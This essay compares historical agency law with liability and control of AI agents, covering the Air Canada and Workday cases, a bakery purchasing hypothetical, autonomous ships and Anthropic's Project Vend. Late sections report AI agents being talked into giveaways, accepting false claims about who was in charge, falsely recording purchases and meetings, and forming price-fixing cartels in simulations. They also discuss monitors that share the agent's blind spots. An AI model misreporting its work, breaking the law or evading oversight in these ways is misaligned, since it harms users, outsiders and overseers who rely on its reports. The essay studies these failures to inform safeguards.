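Skinner and the heirs of the Englishmen killed at Amboyna could make claims of their own, unlike the captive Africans killed on the slave ship *Zong*. In November 1781 the ship, under its master Luke Collingwood, overshot Jamaica, and the crew later said that water was running short. Over several days they threw about 130 of the captives into the sea.

The ship's owners, a group of Liverpool merchants led by William Gregson, had insured the captives at £30 each. Insurers did not normally pay for captives who died of disease, but they might have to pay if a master sacrificed some captives out of necessity to save the rest. The owners could therefore claim £30 for each captive the crew drowned, and their total claim came to nearly £4,000.

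The insurers refused to pay, but a jury found for the owners. In *Gregson v Gilbert* (1783), the insurers asked the Court of King's Bench for a new trial, arguing that the crew's mistake had caused the water shortage. There was also evidence that rain had fallen before the last killings. Lord Mansfield, the Chief Justice, said that the jury had treated the case "as if horses had been thrown overboard". The court ordered a new trial because the evidence did not establish that the killings had been necessary, as the owners claimed. There is no record that the new trial took place.

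The court had to decide only whether the owners or the insurers should bear the loss of property. Even if the insurers had won, the families of the dead would have received nothing. The campaigner Granville Sharp tried and failed to have the crew prosecuted for murder. Exact records of the deaths, like those the Royal African Company demanded, would have done more to help the owners with their claim than to help the captives.

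### The nawab's account

In 1781, during a war with neighboring Mysore, Muhammad Ali, the nawab of the Carnatic in south-east India, assigned his revenues to the East India Company to pay what he owed it for troops. He later sued the Company in the Court of Chancery, alleging that it had collected more than his debt. He had good lawyers, and an English judge could easily understand his claim. He asked the court to order an account and make the Company pay him the balance (Davis 2022, *Empire in Equity*).

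The Company replied that it and the nawab were both sovereigns, so no ordinary court could enforce their treaties. The nawab's lawyers answered that the Company was a corporation, which would soon cease to exist unless Parliament renewed its powers. In 1791 the Lord Chancellor, Thurlow, rejected the Company's plea. According to *British Acts of State in English Courts* (Perreau-Saussine, 2008), he objected that a defendant who denies one court's jurisdiction should name another court that has it. He called a plea that no court anywhere could hear the case "absurd, and repugnant in terms".

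The Company then filed a fuller answer, which relied on its later agreements with the nawab. By 1793 Thurlow had left office, and the judges who replaced him dismissed the suit. They held that the agreement was "not mercantile in its nature, but political", and that the Company had acted like an independent state in making it. The nawab appealed to the House of Lords but died in 1795, which ended the case. In 1801 the Company took over the government of the Carnatic.

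Perreau-Saussine thinks the nawab's suit was in effect a contest between the Company and his private creditors. These creditors, who included Company servants, several of its directors and fourteen members of Parliament, had lent to him at up to 25 per cent interest. The Company's lawyers suggested that the nawab knew nothing about the suit. The private creditors claimed £30 million in new debts, but investigators eventually accepted only a twentieth of that. Whoever won, the money would come from taxes on the people of the Carnatic, who had no part in the case.

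Robert Clive had done better with a similar claim. In 1763 he wanted the Company to keep paying him an annual income that the nawab of Bengal had granted him. Thurlow, then a rising lawyer, advised the Company that Chancery could not decide the claim because the claim depended on a foreign ruler's authority and on force used abroad. Others disagreed, and Davis reports that the Company, worried about losing and about bad publicity, let Clive have the income for ten years.

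### A children's carriage and an iron funnel

The Carnatic decision became an early precedent for the English doctrine of *act of state*, under which courts refuse a remedy for some acts of government policy abroad. Perreau-Saussine finds three justifications for the doctrine. One is that such acts are political and outside the law altogether. Another is that international law governs them, so an English court is the wrong place to challenge them. The third is that the government may have good reason to seize property or use force, but can rely on the doctrine only if it offers fair compensation.

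Perreau-Saussine favors the third version, which would let a government act in an emergency but still make it bear the cost. Courts dealing with the Company in India usually refused any remedy. In an 1830 case, the Supreme Court of Bombay had awarded a nobleman's estate nearly two million rupees for treasure that the Company's agent had seized. The Privy Council reversed the award because the war had not yet ended when the agent seized the treasure, and said the family could ask only the government for redress.

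In another case, the rajah of Tanjore, in south India, died without a male heir. The Company took over his state and his private property, including children's carriages and women's clothes. The Chief Justice at Madras, Sir Christopher Rawlinson, held that the Company's sovereign powers extended to the state but not to the family's belongings, so the rajah's widow could sue.

The Privy Council disagreed in *Secretary of State in Council of India v Kamachee Boye Sahab* (1859). Lord Kingsdown said that courts had "neither the means of deciding what is right" between independent states nor the power to enforce a decision. He found no legal ground for the seizure and took this as a sign that it was an act of state. A company that seized the carriages without claiming legal title was therefore safe from a suit it might have lost if it had claimed them under a doubtful one.

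The doctrine also defeated creditors of a ruler whose territory the Company later took. In *Doss v. Secretary of State for India in Council* (1875), the claimants represented people who had lent money to the ruler of Oudh, in north India, in the 1790s. The lenders could not have forced him to pay, so they could not force the Company to pay after it annexed Oudh in 1856.

When Parliament transferred the government of India from the Company to the Crown in 1858, it let people sue the Secretary of State wherever they could previously have sued the Company. In 1861 the Supreme Court at Calcutta had to decide whether this allowed the Peninsular and Oriental Steam Navigation Company to sue over an injured carriage horse. The horse was hurt in the city while workmen from a government dockyard were carrying an iron funnel down the middle of the road.

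Chief Justice Peacock held the government liable, as the Supreme Court of India's *Kasturilal Ralia Ram Jain Vs. The State of Uttar Pradesh* (1964) recounts. The East India Company had used sovereign powers without being a sovereign, so it could not claim a king's general immunity. Because a private firm could run a dockyard, the Company would have been liable for its dockyard workmen's carelessness like any other employer. But nobody could sue over an act done under powers that only a sovereign or its delegate could lawfully use.

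This line gave the Company less protection than the defence in the Carnatic case, because the Company could no longer defeat a claim merely by pointing out that it governed. But the line still barred many claims. In the Calcutta High Court's *Nobin Chunder Dey vs The Secretary Of State For India* (1875), a shopkeeper said that he had won licences at a government auction to sell liquor and drugs, paid his deposit and never received the licences. The judges dismissed his claim without deciding whether he was right, because issuing the licences was part of collecting excise duties, which only a sovereign can do.

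India's Supreme Court applied the same reasoning after independence. In 1947 police in Meerut, in north India, seized gold from a merchant they suspected of carrying stolen goods, and a head constable fled to Pakistan with it. The court found the police grossly negligent but rejected the claim for about 11,000 rupees, because the police had used sovereign powers to arrest the merchant and seize the gold. The judges urged India's legislatures to change the law.

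Peacock's test depended on the kind of power the agent used, regardless of the size of the harm. It protected people best against injuries that a private firm could just as easily have caused. It gave them much less protection when the agent taxed them, arrested them or took their country.

### Parliament steps in

Parliament tried to control the Company more closely. The Regulating Act of 1773 put a governor-general and council in charge of Bengal, banned senior officials from taking presents and set up a court of royal judges at Calcutta. But in 1781 Parliament stopped those judges from hearing complaints about what the governor-general and council did in their public capacity.

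The India Act of 1784 created the Board of Control, through which ministers supervised the Company's government, army and revenue. The directors now had to answer to ministers as well as shareholders, but the Act didn't give injured people a right to compensation. The Company's lawyers argued that the nawab should take his complaint to the Board instead of to Chancery. Soon after its creation, the Board had agreed to pay his older private debts in full out of the Carnatic's revenues, without investigating whether the debts were genuine.

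The Company also punished some of its own men. *Corruption and Malfeasance as a Catalyst for East India Company State-building, 1784-1858* (Choi, 2016), an undergraduate thesis based on Company correspondence and legal records, argues that the directors took offences seriously and sometimes spent more on a case than they could hope to recover. They were also willing to use Indian witnesses against English officials when this helped their case. In 1843, a captain said that local people had robbed his stranded ship on the Persian coast, and the Company spent a year investigating whether he had robbed it himself. Senior men could also lose their posts. *Material Turns in British History* (2019) is about the dismissal of Sir Edward Colebrooke, the Company's representative at Delhi.

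This is good evidence against the idea that the directors ignored misconduct. But Choi studied offences that harmed the Company's interests, such as embezzlement and false accounts, so the thesis is much weaker evidence of how they treated agents who enriched the Company at other people's expense. Some offences harmed both the Company and outsiders. An official who extorted money from a village for himself might leave it unable to pay its taxes, so punishing him could protect both the villagers and the Company's revenue.

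The House of Commons impeached Warren Hastings, who governed Bengal from 1772 to 1785, for harm that had profited his principal, the East India Company. In 1762 Hastings had himself described shopkeepers fleeing from the Company's soldiers. The Commons accused him of extorting money from Chait Singh, the raja of Benares, and of helping the nawab of Oudh seize the treasure of his own mother and grandmother. The nawab used the treasure to pay his debts to the Company.

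Hastings replied that the Company had been fighting for its survival and needed money for its armies. He also said that Indian rulers had always made such demands on their dependants, and that the two women had supported a rebellion. Edmund Burke, who led the prosecution, called the argument from local custom "geographical morality", meaning that it made an official's duties depend on where he was. The trial before the House of Lords began in February 1788 and ended in April 1795, when the Lords acquitted Hastings on every charge. Parliament used impeachment only once more, against the politician Henry Dundas. *'The Manager in Distress'* (Hutchison, 2017) describes his case.

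The Lords had to decide only whether Hastings was guilty of the crimes charged, so his acquittal does not show that he treated the two women fairly. The Company was not on trial, and convicting Hastings would not have made it return the treasure. After the trial, the Company granted him a pension of £4,000 a year.

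## Who answers for an AI agent under present law?

Parliament could try Warren Hastings for what he did in the East India Company's service, but no one can try an AI agent, because under present law it is neither a person nor an agent in the legal sense. It cannot own money or owe damages, so anyone it harms has to find a person or firm to sue and a legal rule that makes that defendant liable for the harm.

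The American Law Institute's 2006 Restatement, the standard summary of agency law in the United States, calls computer programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Legal agency exists only when a principal agrees that an agent will act for him and under his control, and the agent agrees to do so, but software cannot give that consent. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, describes this view as the apparent consensus, but points out that the Restatement limited the claim to the present and cited only one article in support.

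The lack of legal personality doesn't have to let the owner off, since Roman operators had to pay for what their slave shipmasters bought.

### An airline blames its chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a passenger could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. Its answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund. It argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

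In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal took Air Canada to be arguing that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The famous Air Canada case decided rather little. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. It also did not need vicarious liability, because it found that Air Canada itself had failed to take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Air Canada's argument would have been just as weak if a human clerk had given the answer, since Chief Justice Holt had held a merchant liable for his factor's deceit three centuries earlier.

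California has since ruled out a similar defense by statute. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that the AI did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault.

Connecticut has a narrower rule for employers, in force since 1 October 2026. An employer accused of discrimination cannot defend itself by citing its use of an automated hiring tool, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. The state's human rights commission may consider the employer's tests for bias, but testing does not guarantee protection.

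### When the software's seller is the agent

Derek Mobley, an African American man over forty who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday software to screen applicants. All of them rejected him. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection within an hour. He sued Workday for discrimination.

Federal law forbids employers to discriminate, and defines "employer" to include an employer's agents. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the main claims go ahead on that basis. She reasoned that if employers had delegated the task of rejecting applicants to Workday, as Mobley alleged, then Workday was their agent and could be liable itself. She saw nothing in the statutes that treated delegation to an automated agent differently from delegation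 to a human one.

The agent in this case is Workday, the company, not its software. To explain why Workday's status as an agent mattered, Lin imagined a vendor that knows its tool screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, while the employers who use the tool are unaware of this. The employers would not have intended to discriminate, so if the law did not reach the vendor, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

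No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone. In June 2026 Lin refused to dismiss most of the amended claims, including some under California law, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim. On 10 November Workday asked the court to break up that group and to refuse permission for wider class actions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The hearing is set for 9 March 2027.

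Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that each employer switched on and configured the features, that recruiters made the decisions, and that a court would therefore have to decide job by job whether Workday had acted as an agent. If Judge Lin accepts this, her earlier reasoning will stand, but few applicants will be able to use it, because someone turned down for one job can seldom afford an expert to analyze a hiring algorithm.

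### A ruinous order

A hypothetical case illustrates the other routes to compensation. A bakery, the user, subscribes to an AI purchasing agent. One firm, the developer, trained the underlying model, and another, the deployer, built the purchasing service on that model and connected it to suppliers. The bakery tells the agent to stock up on flour for the holidays. The bakery needs 50 sacks at $20 each, but the agent orders 5,000 from a mill for $100,000. If the bakery resells the 4,950 extra sacks at $12 each, it loses $39,600.

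The mill sues on the contract. Under a 1999 uniform law that nearly every American state has adopted, computer systems can form a contract even if no human knew about it at the time.

The 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, from the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), covers the matter more fully, but it has no legal force until a country enacts it. Between the parties to a contract, it attributes what an automated system does to the person who used the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. The order would therefore bind the bakery even though the bakery never expected it. But the mill could not rely on the order if the bakery could not reasonably have expected it and the mill knew or should have known this.

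If the bakery has bought 50 sacks every December for six years, the mill should probably call before it ships 5,000. Africanus expected similar care from someone who lent a shipmaster money for a sail. The mill has a stronger case if the bakery is a new customer, because then the order does not look strange.

If the mill's own sales system accepted the order, nobody there may have read it, and it becomes unclear whose knowledge counts. The Singapore Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange, a trading program sold ether for about 250 times the market price, and the exchange canceled the trades. The court held that the exchange had broken its contract. To decide whether the seller had knowingly exploited a mistake, the majority considered what the programmer knew and intended when he wrote the program. This test is workable for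 a program that follows fixed rules but much harder to apply to an AI agent, because nobody wrote the rule that produced the order for 5,000 sacks.

Some businesses accept the losses their AI tools cause. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) mentions an owner who honored the wrong prices that AI tools had quoted to customers.

If the bakery has to pay the mill, it may try to recover its $39,600 from the deployer. Their contract probably limits what the bakery can claim, perhaps to a year's subscription fees. To succeed in *negligence*, the bakery has to show that the deployer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the loss. It has a fairly good argument that the deployer was careless, because the deployer could easily have made the agent ask before spending more than, say, $2,000.

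The bigger obstacle is that courts often refuse damages in negligence for purely financial harm, as they did for the dockworkers who lost work after the Baltimore bridge collapse. Moffatt recovered money under an exception for careless statements that a customer reasonably relies on. The bakery would also have trouble if it had switched off a confirmation step itself. If everyone was reasonably careful, negligence law leaves the loss with the bakery.

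*Product liability* makes the maker of a defective product pay for the harm it causes, even if the maker was careful. EU member states must apply a new Product Liability Directive from 9 December 2026, for products that reach the market after that date. The directive expressly treats software as a product, and the maker can be liable for a defect caused by a later update under its control. The victim still has to prove the defect and its link to the harm, but a court may presume either one if the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows it is likely.

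None of this would help the bakery, because the directive does not cover a firm's bad purchases. It compensates individuals for injury and for damage to property or data that they do not use purely for work. American law is similar. In 1986 the Supreme Court refused to let the charterers of four supertankers recover in tort for defective turbines that had damaged only the turbines themselves.

Now suppose the agent orders peanut flour instead of wheat, and a customer has an allergic reaction. In the EU, the customer could claim from the bakery, as the bread's maker, without proving that it was careless. If the purchasing software was defective, the customer could also claim from the software's maker. That claim would be less certain in the United States, because courts have not settled whether software counts as a product.

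| Claim | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Mill claims $100,000 from the bakery in contract | Succeeds, unless the mill should have noticed the mistake |
| Bakery claims $39,600 from the deployer in contract | Recovers little if the contract caps the claim |
| Bakery claims $39,600 from the deployer or developer in negligence | Usually fails, because the loss is purely financial |
| Bakery claims $39,600 under the EU directive | Fails |
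| Customer with an allergy claims under the EU directive | Succeeds against the bakery, and perhaps against the software's maker |

### A wrong with no wrongdoer

Present law gives the least protection to an outsider who has no contract and no physical injury. Suppose the agent, bargaining for a lower price, tells several suppliers that a rival bakery is about to go bankrupt. The suppliers believe this false claim and stop giving the rival credit. An employer would be vicariously liable if an employee did this at work, but when software does it, the rival may have to prove that some person was careless or dishonest, even though perhaps nobody was.

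The bakery's liability depends partly on an old disagreement about whose wrong an employer pays for. On the servant's tort theory, the bakery owes nothing, because software cannot commit a tort. On the master's tort theory, a court can ask whether the act would have been wrongful if the bakery had done it. *Broom v Morgan* slightly supports the master's tort theory, but the careless husband in that case was a person, so it does not settle the question for software.

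Anat Lior proposed in 2020 that courts fill the gap by analogy, treating an AI system like an employee and holding the people it acts for strictly liable, so that a victim would not have to prove carelessness. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin call AI systems "risky agents without intentions" and argue that the law should hold the systems' actions to objective standards because they have no intentions to assess.

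Other scholars think the analogy fails. Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt quotes, argues that agency law stops being useful when an AI system is at its fastest, most autonomous and most opaque, because a principal does not answer for acts beyond the agent's actual or apparent authority. This argument is persuasive for contracts but much less so for wrongs. Sandles had no authority to steal Emily Lloyd's cottages, but his employer was still liable for her loss.

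Chesterman's better objection is that agency law assumes the agent is responsible for what it does, and an AI system is not. Shawn Bayern adds that the analogy complicates the law needlessly. A legislature could make the user of an AI agent strictly liable without calling the software anybody's agent.

### Which principal?

Lior's proposal also requires a court to decide who the principal is. This was usually easy in shipping, where one owner or operator appointed the master, but several firms shape an AI agent.

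| | Merchant ship | The bakery's purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who formed the agent's skills and habits? | Earlier captains and employers | The developer, by training the model |
| Who chose the agent? | The owner | The deployer chose the model, and the bakery chose the service |
| Who gave the orders? | The owner | All three, through the developer's general rules, the deployer's standing instructions and the bakery's request |
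| Who knew its record? | The owner, from past voyages | Mostly the developer and the deployer |
| Who could correct or replace it? | The owner | The developer or deployer by an update, the bakery by canceling |
| Who profited? | The owner | All three |

The developer of an AI agent has no counterpart in shipping. Shipmasters were not manufactured products, so a merchant whose cargo was lost had no manufacturer to sue for the master's conduct.

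Some scholars would hold makers liable for nearly all the harm their products cause. In 2019 Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin proposed that, once highly automated cars were common, their manufacturers should pay for all bodily injuries arising from their use, without proof of a defect. The main argument is that only the maker can correct the design. Suppose 100,000 bakeries use the same agent and each loses an average of $30 a year to bad orders. Another $1 million of testing would halve those losses, saving the bakeries $1.5 million a year. A developer liable for the losses would have reason to pay for that testing, but no single bakery would, because it would save only $15 a year.

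One argument for making users pay is that they can prevent some mistakes more easily than the developer can. Only the bakery knows that it has never needed more than 200 sacks in a month, and it can set a limit in a few minutes. It has less reason to do so if the developer pays for every mistake. Users can also put a general model to purposes its developer never had in mind. The developer may have little connection to the harm, and can say, as Workday does, that its customers made the decisions.

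It seems sensible to let an outsider claim in full from whichever firm is easiest to find, and let the firms divide the loss afterwards. Roman law applied this rule when a ship had several operators, and the EU directive does the same when more than one firm is liable for a defective product. The rule works only if those firms can pay, and dividing the loss may take years of litigation over whether the model, the service or the user's request caused the mistake.

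Kolt also wants the law to divide liability among the people who design, operate and use AI agents. Kolt uses agency law to identify what can go wrong with AI agents, but does not apply it to them directly. For example, if a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months, it is unclear whether the agent may use any website, how often it must report back, and whether it may pass work on to other agents. Shipowners faced the same questions about substitute masters and distant factors.

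Desai and Riedl focus more on how engineers build the agent. They treat agency law as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet. Part of their solution is the *API*, the interface through which one company's software makes requests to another's. In the bakery's case, the mill's system could reject any order above a set amount. An unauthorized order would then fail instead of leading to a lawsuit over who has to pay for it. They also want developers to train models in an agent's duty of loyalty, which they find missing from current computer science.

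Desai and Riedl worry that treating software like a human agent helps people who want to argue that it is, or soon will be, conscious. *Moffatt* shows a more immediate danger, which is that a company can present its software as an independent actor to avoid paying. Lior uses similar language for the opposite purpose, to make the principal pay without proof of fault. The word "agent" therefore matters less than whether the law still holds someone behind the software liable.

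### A master on shore

Cargo ships that can navigate without a human decision raise these problems in shipping, where the older law began. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, adopted a safety code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships. The code took effect on 1 July but is not yet mandatory. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) gives 1 January 2032 as the expected start date for a binding version.

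IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* defines an agent as a human or software that performs or supervises the control of the ship. Only a human can be master, though, and every ship should have one who is responsible for it in every mode of operation and has the means to intervene. The master can work from a remote operations center on shore, but should be on board if anyone else is, according to Infomarine's *IMO reaches milestone with the adoption of first ever MASS Code*.

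The code changes the job of the master, who for centuries was the agent nobody could supervise. Under the code, a master on shore supervises software on a ship that may be thousands of miles away.

A responsible human is useful only if he can act, so under the code whoever has to take control should get ample time and enough information to understand the situation. The ship should also have at least one predefined *fallback state*, which it enters when it can no longer operate within its planned limits.

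The code does not settle who pays after an accident. gCaptain reported that the IMO's earlier review had listed the master's legal role, the duties of remote operators and liability for automated decisions as unresolved. The code resolves much of the question of the master's role, but none of its 24 chapters is about compensation.

Suppose an autonomous ship runs down a fishing boat at night. If the master on shore ignored an alarm for ten minutes, he was careless, and his employer is vicariously liable in the ordinary way. If the alarm sounded only eight seconds before the collision, he may have done nothing wrong. The fisherman then has to show either that someone else was careless, such as the owner who bought the system or the firm that maintained it, or that the software was defective.

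Under the Collision Convention of 1910, which many shipping countries follow, victims bear their own losses when a collision is accidental. But the convention refers to the fault of the vessel, so a court could ask whether the ship had kept a proper lookout and given way as the collision rules require, without deciding whether a person or a program had failed. The fisherman would then have much the same protection against software as against a careless crew.

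The code should at least make it easier to find out what happened. Under the code, ships should keep a record of their automated decisions for at least 30 days, and investigators should be able to trace software to the firms that developed, deployed or operated it. The code directs owners to give these records to governments and accident investigators, but it does not mention giving them to the fisherman.

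## Can instructions, audits and incentives control AI agents?

A fisherman hit by an autonomous ship would rather the collision had been prevented than have to sue over it. Historically, shipowners tried to prevent losses through orders, audits and pay, and a firm that uses AI agents can try similar methods.

*Project Vend* (2025) describes a test in which the AI developer Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI agents, let a version of Anthropic's model Claude run a small shop in an office.

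### An AI shopkeeper

In early 2025 the shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Andon Labs employees restocked the shop and, without Claudius knowing, also acted as the wholesaler.

Claudius lost money. One customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It bought a lot of metal cubes and priced them below cost. Customers also persuaded it to give them discount codes and free goods. One of them pointed out that almost everyone who used the shop qualified for its 25 per cent employee discount. Anthropic reports that Claudius then announced that it would end discount codes, but brought them back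 within days.

For the second phase, Anthropic used newer versions of Claude and gave the agent, Claudius, better tools, including stock records that always showed what it had paid. A second AI agent, named Seymour Cash, became its chief executive, and a third sold branded clothing. The business expanded to four machines in San Francisco, New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare. One of the most useful changes was making Claudius check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price.

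The shop remained easy to cheat. Anthropic lent it to the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom, where journalists talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson now doubts that humans could run the machine much better. Larger and newer AI-run businesses have gone less well. The headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes Andon's San Francisco shop as having no customers and losing money fast. On Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, where AI agents start real companies, eight of the listed companies had each lost between $18 and $503, though many new businesses lose money at first.

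### Limits that software can enforce

The Royal African Company could order a captain to pay no more than a set price, but it learned what he had paid only when it received his books after the voyage. A payment system can reject an AI agent's purchase if it exceeds the limit. Anthropic let its agent Claudius compare prices in a web browser but gave it no way to pay, so a human had to approve every order.

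A spending limit partly makes up for the fact that software cannot pay for its mistakes. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) describes a human agent who is allowed to spend $100 on a delivery, spends $150, and may have to pay the extra $50 himself. The paper also mentions a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees. The bot had no money to refund, but a $10 limit would have blocked the purchase.

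*Permissions* control which tools and records an agent can use. A bakery could let its purchasing agent read the stock records but not change the payroll. The limit holds even if the agent misunderstands its orders. Andon Labs similarly limited the power of the agent at its San Francisco store. The agent chose two workers, but Andon Labs employs them and guarantees their pay.

A spending limit doesn't stop an agent from giving things away. After Seymour Cash took charge, discounts fell by about 80 per cent and the number of free items halved. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each meant losing the full price of an item. Even if Anthropic had programmed the checkout to reject prices below cost, it would have needed a separate rule for refunds.

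A spending limit can also miss a small deal that is illegal. An engineer asked Claudius for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Seymour Cash proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, a $260 deal that few firms would have checked. It would have broken a 1958 American law against trading onion futures, and the agents dropped it only because another employee warned them. Claudius, which had no authority to hire anyone, also offered someone a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage.

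Limits inside a firm's software don't help a seller who cannot see them. Ulpian's customer likewise could not know that the shipowner had forbidden his shipmaster to carry marble. A *signed payment mandate* lets the seller check the limits. Suppose the bakery approves a short digital statement that its agent may buy up to $1,500 of flour before 20 December. The bakery's device adds a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The agent sends the mandate with its order, and the mill's software checks the order against the mandate.

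An order for $100,000 of flour would then fail, and a mill that accepted it anyway could hardly say the agent had misled it. The mandate also protects the mill, because the bakery cannot easily disown a $1,000 order that fits the mandate.

The mandate proves what the bakery signed, which may differ from what it needed. If the bakery needed 50 sacks at $20 each, the agent could buy 75 sacks at that price, or 50 at $30 each, and still stay within the $1,500 limit. A narrower mandate would prevent both mistakes, but the bakery would have to know the right quantity and price in advance. Merchants who wrote sailing orders had the same difficulty.

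The agent could instead ask the user for approval before acting. The telegraph reduced a shipmaster's emergency powers by letting him consult the owner, and a message from an AI agent costs almost nothing to send. But reading messages takes attention, and a baker who gets fifty requests for approval every day will probably start approving them unread. *Agents Aren't Agents* warns that the companies providing AI agents could also use such approvals to present a harmful outcome as the user's own decision.

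An agent also needs a reliable way to identify who may give it orders. When staff voted on a name for the AI chief executive, one employee told Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a name suggested by a colleague called Mihir. Claudius eventually announced that Mihir was the actual chief executive, and the people running the project had to take back control. A later Andon agent, Vendo, did better against journalists at *Fortune*, rejecting a forged letter on hotel stationery that named senior staff. But a firm would be safer if its software took orders only from verified accounts, because it would then rely less on the agent's ability to detect lies.

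### An agent that refuses unlawful orders

Instructions, audits and incentives help a principal get what he wants, so they do little to protect outsiders he wants to cheat. *Agents Aren't Agents* gives the example of someone who is selling a house with a crack in it and tells an agent to describe the house as well maintained. A human agent may refuse because he could lose his license or be sued, but an AI agent without safeguards would write the false description. The paper uses O'Keefe and colleagues' term "AI henchmen" for systems that carry out even illegal orders.

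*Law-following AI* proposes building agents that refuse to break the law for their users. It argues that the user's liability alone can fail to deter illegal acts. Suppose an illegal act would earn the bakery $10,000, with a one in ten chance of being discovered and costing it $50,000. The expected penalty is $5,000, so an agent that considers only the bakery's finances would go ahead. It could also delete messages to make discovery less likely. A law-following agent would refuse to commit the act, however small the chance of discovery.

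Another argument for giving AI agents a duty to obey the law is equal treatment. A human employee is personally liable for many of the wrongs he commits at work, even if his employer must pay for them too. An AI agent without that duty would have fewer constraints than the person it replaced.

An agent has to know the law before it can follow it. Seymour Cash canceled the onion contract once someone explained the problem, which is some evidence that agents will correct honest mistakes. The evidence is less encouraging when breaking the law is profitable. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Anthropic's model Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 internal runs of a simulated business. Price-fixing is a well-known offence, so ignorance is a less likely explanation.

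Many legal rules are also vague, so someone must decide how doubtful an order's legality has to be before an agent refuses it. An agent that refused every doubtful order would be useless for much ordinary business, while one that always gave its user the benefit of the doubt would do little to protect outsiders. Whoever set the threshold, most likely the developer, would be interpreting the law for millions of users.

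Agents that follow the law would also do whatever harm it allows. The nawab of the Carnatic sued the East India Company, but English judges dismissed the suit because they considered his agreement with the Company political. An agent working for the Company could have kept collecting the nawab's revenues without breaking any rule those judges would enforce.

### Records without the distance

Kolt points out that developers can design AI agents to record their activities automatically, and that researchers can run experiments on them that would be impossible with people. Chartered companies had to wait for ships to bring home the books, but an agent's owner can inspect its records without that delay. A tester can also repeat the same task many times, which the Royal African Company could not do with a captain's voyage. If a fault appears in one run out of a thousand, 3,000 runs give the tester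 about a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

Tests cover only the situations that testers think of, and few would have thought of onion futures. Test results also go out of date when the developer updates the model.

Logs let a company see what a distant agent did, but someone has to read them. The network in Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) had seven vending machines and a little over 500 users, so a few people could probably have read a good share of the conversations. Suppose instead that a company's agents place 10,000 orders a day and a person needs two minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take 333 hours a day, or about 42 people working eight-hour days. If ten of each day's orders are bad and the company checks a random 1 per cent, it will find a bad one about every ten days. Checking every order above $2,000 instead would catch the ruinous flour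 order but miss a small lie to a supplier.

The agent's own account may also be false. On 31 March 2025 Claudius began to claim that it was a person, and the next morning it promised to deliver goods in a blue blazer and red tie. Its notes later described a meeting that never happened, in which Anthropic's security staff explained that someone had modified it as an April Fool's joke. In 2026 Vendo, while handling dozens of requests at once, recorded that it had obtained items when it had not. It then ordered everything the night before the journalists needed it.

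The best defense is to compare the agent's account with a record the agent did not write. The Royal African Company did this by checking captains' sales books against its factors' receipts. A payment system's records would have shown that Vendo had bought nothing. This works well for purchases but much less well for research, because no receipt shows whether an experiment supports the agent's conclusion.

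Many models also write out intermediate reasoning, which a supervisor can read. Kolt cautions that this text might not reflect how a model reached its decision. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that the most advanced models are becoming harder to monitor.

### When the monitor is another copy

One way to save human attention is to have AI agents watch each other, much as the Royal African Company used captains to watch its factors. An AI agent named Seymour Cash had to approve the financial decisions of another, Claudius. It approved roughly eight out of every nine requests to treat customers leniently and refused more than a hundred.

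A ship's captain might take a bribe to ignore a factor's cheating. Seymour Cash could miss Claudius's mistakes even without a motive to ignore them, because both agents ran on the same underlying model and, according to Anthropic, shared many blind spots. The two sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence".

Suppose an agent and its monitor each fail to notice one bad deal in five. Only one bad deal in 25 gets past both if their mistakes are independent, but one in five does if they share a model and miss the same deals. In that case the monitor catches nothing the agent missed and creates a false sense of security. A monitor from another developer should do better, although models trained on similar material may still share weaknesses.

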